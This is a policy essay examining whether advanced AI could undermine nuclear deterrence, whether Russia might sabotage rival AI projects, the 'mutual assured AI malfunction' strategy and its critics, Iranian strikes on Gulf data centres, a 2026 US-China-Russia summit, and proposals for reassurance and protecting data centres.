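1. Advanced AI could let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces or block their retaliation.
2. The threatened state would recognise this while it could still act.
3. It could not save its deterrent by catching up in AI or changing its forces.
4. Sabotage or war would stop the leader, or delay it for long enough.
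5. Acting would be less dangerous than waiting.

If all five are true, the state has a reason to act before its deterrent fails. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) names Russia as a country that might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A deterrent works if enough weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. To defeat it, a country would have to destroy nearly all the weapons, stop the order to launch them, or shoot them down. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the same interview, doubt that AI will make this possible. Pimpale thinks AI could do so by the mid-2030s (*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, 2026).

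Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, because seawater blocks radar and the boats make less noise than the ocean around them. A single surviving submarine may carry 200 warheads. Pimpale expects satellites with radar and lasers to detect some of them, which underwater drones would then follow. Winter-Levy replies that watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and that navies would respond with decoys and jamming.

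Russia also moves missiles on large trucks. AI is good at spotting such trucks in satellite images, which would shrink the area an attacker has to search. Russia could respond with netting, decoys and faster trucks, none of which requires advanced AI. The attacker would also need near-perfect results. If Russia had 100 launchers and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be about 37%.

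Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale argues that AI could make defence cheaper than attack. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to build more. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender could afford to build more.

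That would be a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the two weapons cost the same. Even a tenfold reduction looks difficult. Research and administration make up about half of spending at one of the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, and 70% at the other. Eliminating that spending would cut total costs by a factor of two to three, and the rest of the reduction would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Some parts could become much cheaper. For example, a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

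Winter-Levy is least certain about cyberattacks on the networks that carry launch orders. A successful attack might delay retaliation, but several countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate if an attack destroyed its leadership. British submarine commanders carry a letter in which the prime minister may tell them to fire back. Nobody can rehearse a complete disarming strike, so a leader who ordered one would risk losing whole cities if it failed.

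AI therefore looks unlikely to neutralize Russia's deterrent within the next several years, provided Russia has time to adapt. Lalwani accepts that a very sudden advance in AI could change this.

### Whether Russia would act on the fear

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, so the Kremlin would not dismiss the danger, but it would find it harder to recognise when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals cannot easily observe each other's progress towards superintelligence. Russia would notice thousands of new interceptors in orbit, but by then the AI that designed them would already exist. Pimpale thinks sabotage works only if it comes early.

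Russia could also protect its deterrent without a war. It could build more missiles, keep more of them on alert, or rely on weapons that missile defences cannot stop, such as Poseidon, its long-range nuclear torpedo. Pimpale thinks a leader in AI could eventually counter each new silo for less than Russia paid to build it. The extra missiles might still protect Russia for years, during which attacking would be riskier than waiting.

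A Russian attack on a rival's AI might not achieve much. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Russia would have the same problem, and if it disabled American AI, China would take the lead.

The risk of retaliation is the best reason for Russia to hold back from an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A leader who saw a 10% chance of losing the nuclear deterrent would be foolish to order an attack that carried a 20% risk of nuclear war. Only a leader who was nearly certain of losing it might reasonably order the attack.

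A deliberate Russian war over AI is therefore very unlikely in the next few years. Smaller reactions are more plausible, because governments may resort to them out of fear alone. Pimpale expects worried governments to expand their arsenals, shorten the time for decisions, and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack. Each of these steps makes an accidental nuclear war more likely.

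### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turn this fear into a strategy they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Each state expects this, so none makes the bid. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to stop a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. The United States and Israel did something similar when they used cyberattacks to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

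Sabotage could range from covert interference to open attack, with milder steps coming first as warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, let others verify what their projects are doing, and avoid protecting those projects so heavily that rivals panic. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, but would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

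Wildeford and Delaney, MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, and *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) all criticise the idea. The table lists some of the main objections and Hendrycks and Khoja's replies.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| AI advances in small steps, so no event is as unmistakable as a missile launch | Fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and vague threats can also deter |
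| AI could go from that red line to superintelligence within weeks | Most projections say months or years |
| Stopping voluntarily costs a country about as much as sabotage would, so it may as well race | Rising pressure would still slow the project and force it to spend on protection |
| A government might attack because of poor intelligence | Any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without MAIM |

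The last reply is the least convincing, because a declared policy of sabotage gives each government more reason to expect an attack and prepare its own, even if a race also tempts them to attack. Mazarr and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence but also warns that if developers make their systems very hard to sabotage covertly, only the threat of missile attack will remain. MAIM is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a way to keep the peace.

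### Three or more players

Hendrycks and colleagues write that rivals would sabotage "any" state's bid for dominance, but most of the debate is about the United States and China. Russia has no frontier project for others to sabotage in return, so in its case the threat is not mutual. A government that wants to deter Russian sabotage has to threaten something else, such as sanctions or military retaliation.

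A third player also makes it harder to know whom to blame for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, but when there are only two players, the victim has an obvious suspect. If Russia were also involved, it could disable an American data centre and leave Washington suspecting China. The United States and China might then abandon an agreement that both had kept.

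Mistakes also become more likely as more states watch the leader. Suppose each has a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that it must attack. With eight such states, the chance that at least one makes this mistake in a given year is 34%, if their mistakes are independent.

A third country could also make the parties to an agreement more likely to comply. The United States and China might quietly overlook each other's violations, but Russia would have strong reason to expose them.

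### Data centres as targets in the Iran war

Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026, early in the American and Israeli war on Iran, did lasting damage. About six months later, Amazon's cloud division said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have hit Amazon's central site in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

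The attacks also made investors' decisions harder. OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its planned space at the Abu Dhabi campus by September, according to MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

These were commercial cloud sites close to Iran, and the war had already begun, so the attacks are weak evidence that any country would start a war to stop AI, or that data centres in Virginia face the same danger. But a country without nuclear weapons put large data centres out of use for at least six months, and Russia has many more missiles and drones than Iran.

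### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first three-way summit of their countries' leaders. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their four-point declaration. The leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum products, and said the International Criminal Court, which has issued an arrest warrant for Putin, must not abuse its jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

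The declaration does not limit any weapons, set a date for the dialogue or mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that Putin conceded it set no ambitious goals and said nobody would have to comply with it. The next day Trump called the meeting one of the "most momentous international summits in many years", according to Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026).

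Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated that statement in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

The promised dialogue could be more useful than the sentence, because China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Trump and Xi discussed AI that day without Putin. No announced talks between the three yet cover how AI might affect nuclear deterrents, the AI issue that most concerns Russia.

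### Whom to include in talks

Washington and Beijing could add AI to the three-way nuclear dialogue and keep their own AI talks separate. Russia has a direct interest and considerable expertise in the safety of nuclear forces. But if it joined talks about limits on AI training, it could block an agreement while giving up almost nothing. Britain and France should join the nuclear talks, since both depend on submarines. North Korea is unlikely to attend, but China could pass on messages.

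Stedman warns that mediators often use inducement, giving a spoiler what it wants, without checking what kind of spoiler they face. Russia's aims are uncertain, so it is safer to treat it as a greedy spoiler. Other states should reassure Russia about its nuclear deterrent but not reward it for refraining from sabotage.

A policy aimed at one spoiler can also help another. In Rwanda, the UN pressured the president to carry out a peace agreement by threatening to withdraw its peacekeepers, but the threat emboldened the extremists outside the agreement. An American cap on missile defences would likewise reassure Moscow but make North Korea's missiles more useful.

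### What reassurance to offer

The three governments could promise not to use AI against one another's nuclear warning and command networks. They would give up little, because such an attack could start a nuclear war anyway. The promise would be hard to verify, so it would calm fears only slightly.

Limits on interceptors in space would be more convincing, since Russia could count them itself. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would accept a treaty that helps only the country that is behind. But the leader would benefit too, because Russia has less reason to launch on a false alarm if it trusts its deterrent. American officials can offer the most before they build a large system, because a limit would then mean cancelling plans rather than dismantling hardware.

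India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, including in years when they fought, under an agreement not to attack those facilities. The nuclear powers could follow this precedent by exchanging lists of their civilian data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide, so the lists would reveal little, but each government would have to leave off sites that also serve its armed forces.

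### How to protect sites

Companies can start by keeping a copy of essential data in another region, which would have saved the data Amazon's customers lost. Copies of model weights need more care, because each one gives thieves another target. Before construction begins, governments that host foreign data centres should settle who provides air defence and whether the owner or the host pays for repairs after an attack.

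In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that rivals could see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. Governments can address much of this concern by choosing protections that keep services running without hiding what a site is doing, such as backups, spare electrical equipment and drone defences. A secret underground training centre, by contrast, would alarm everyone who learned of it.

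A change in Russia's published nuclear doctrine would provide an early warning. The 2024 version lists missile defences and weapons in space among the dangers that its deterrent must counter. If Moscow added foreign AI projects to the list, American officials should ask privately what it fears and bring forward any offer on interceptors. It would be more alarming if Russia dispersed its mobile missiles during a rapid advance in American AI, with no other crisis to explain the move.
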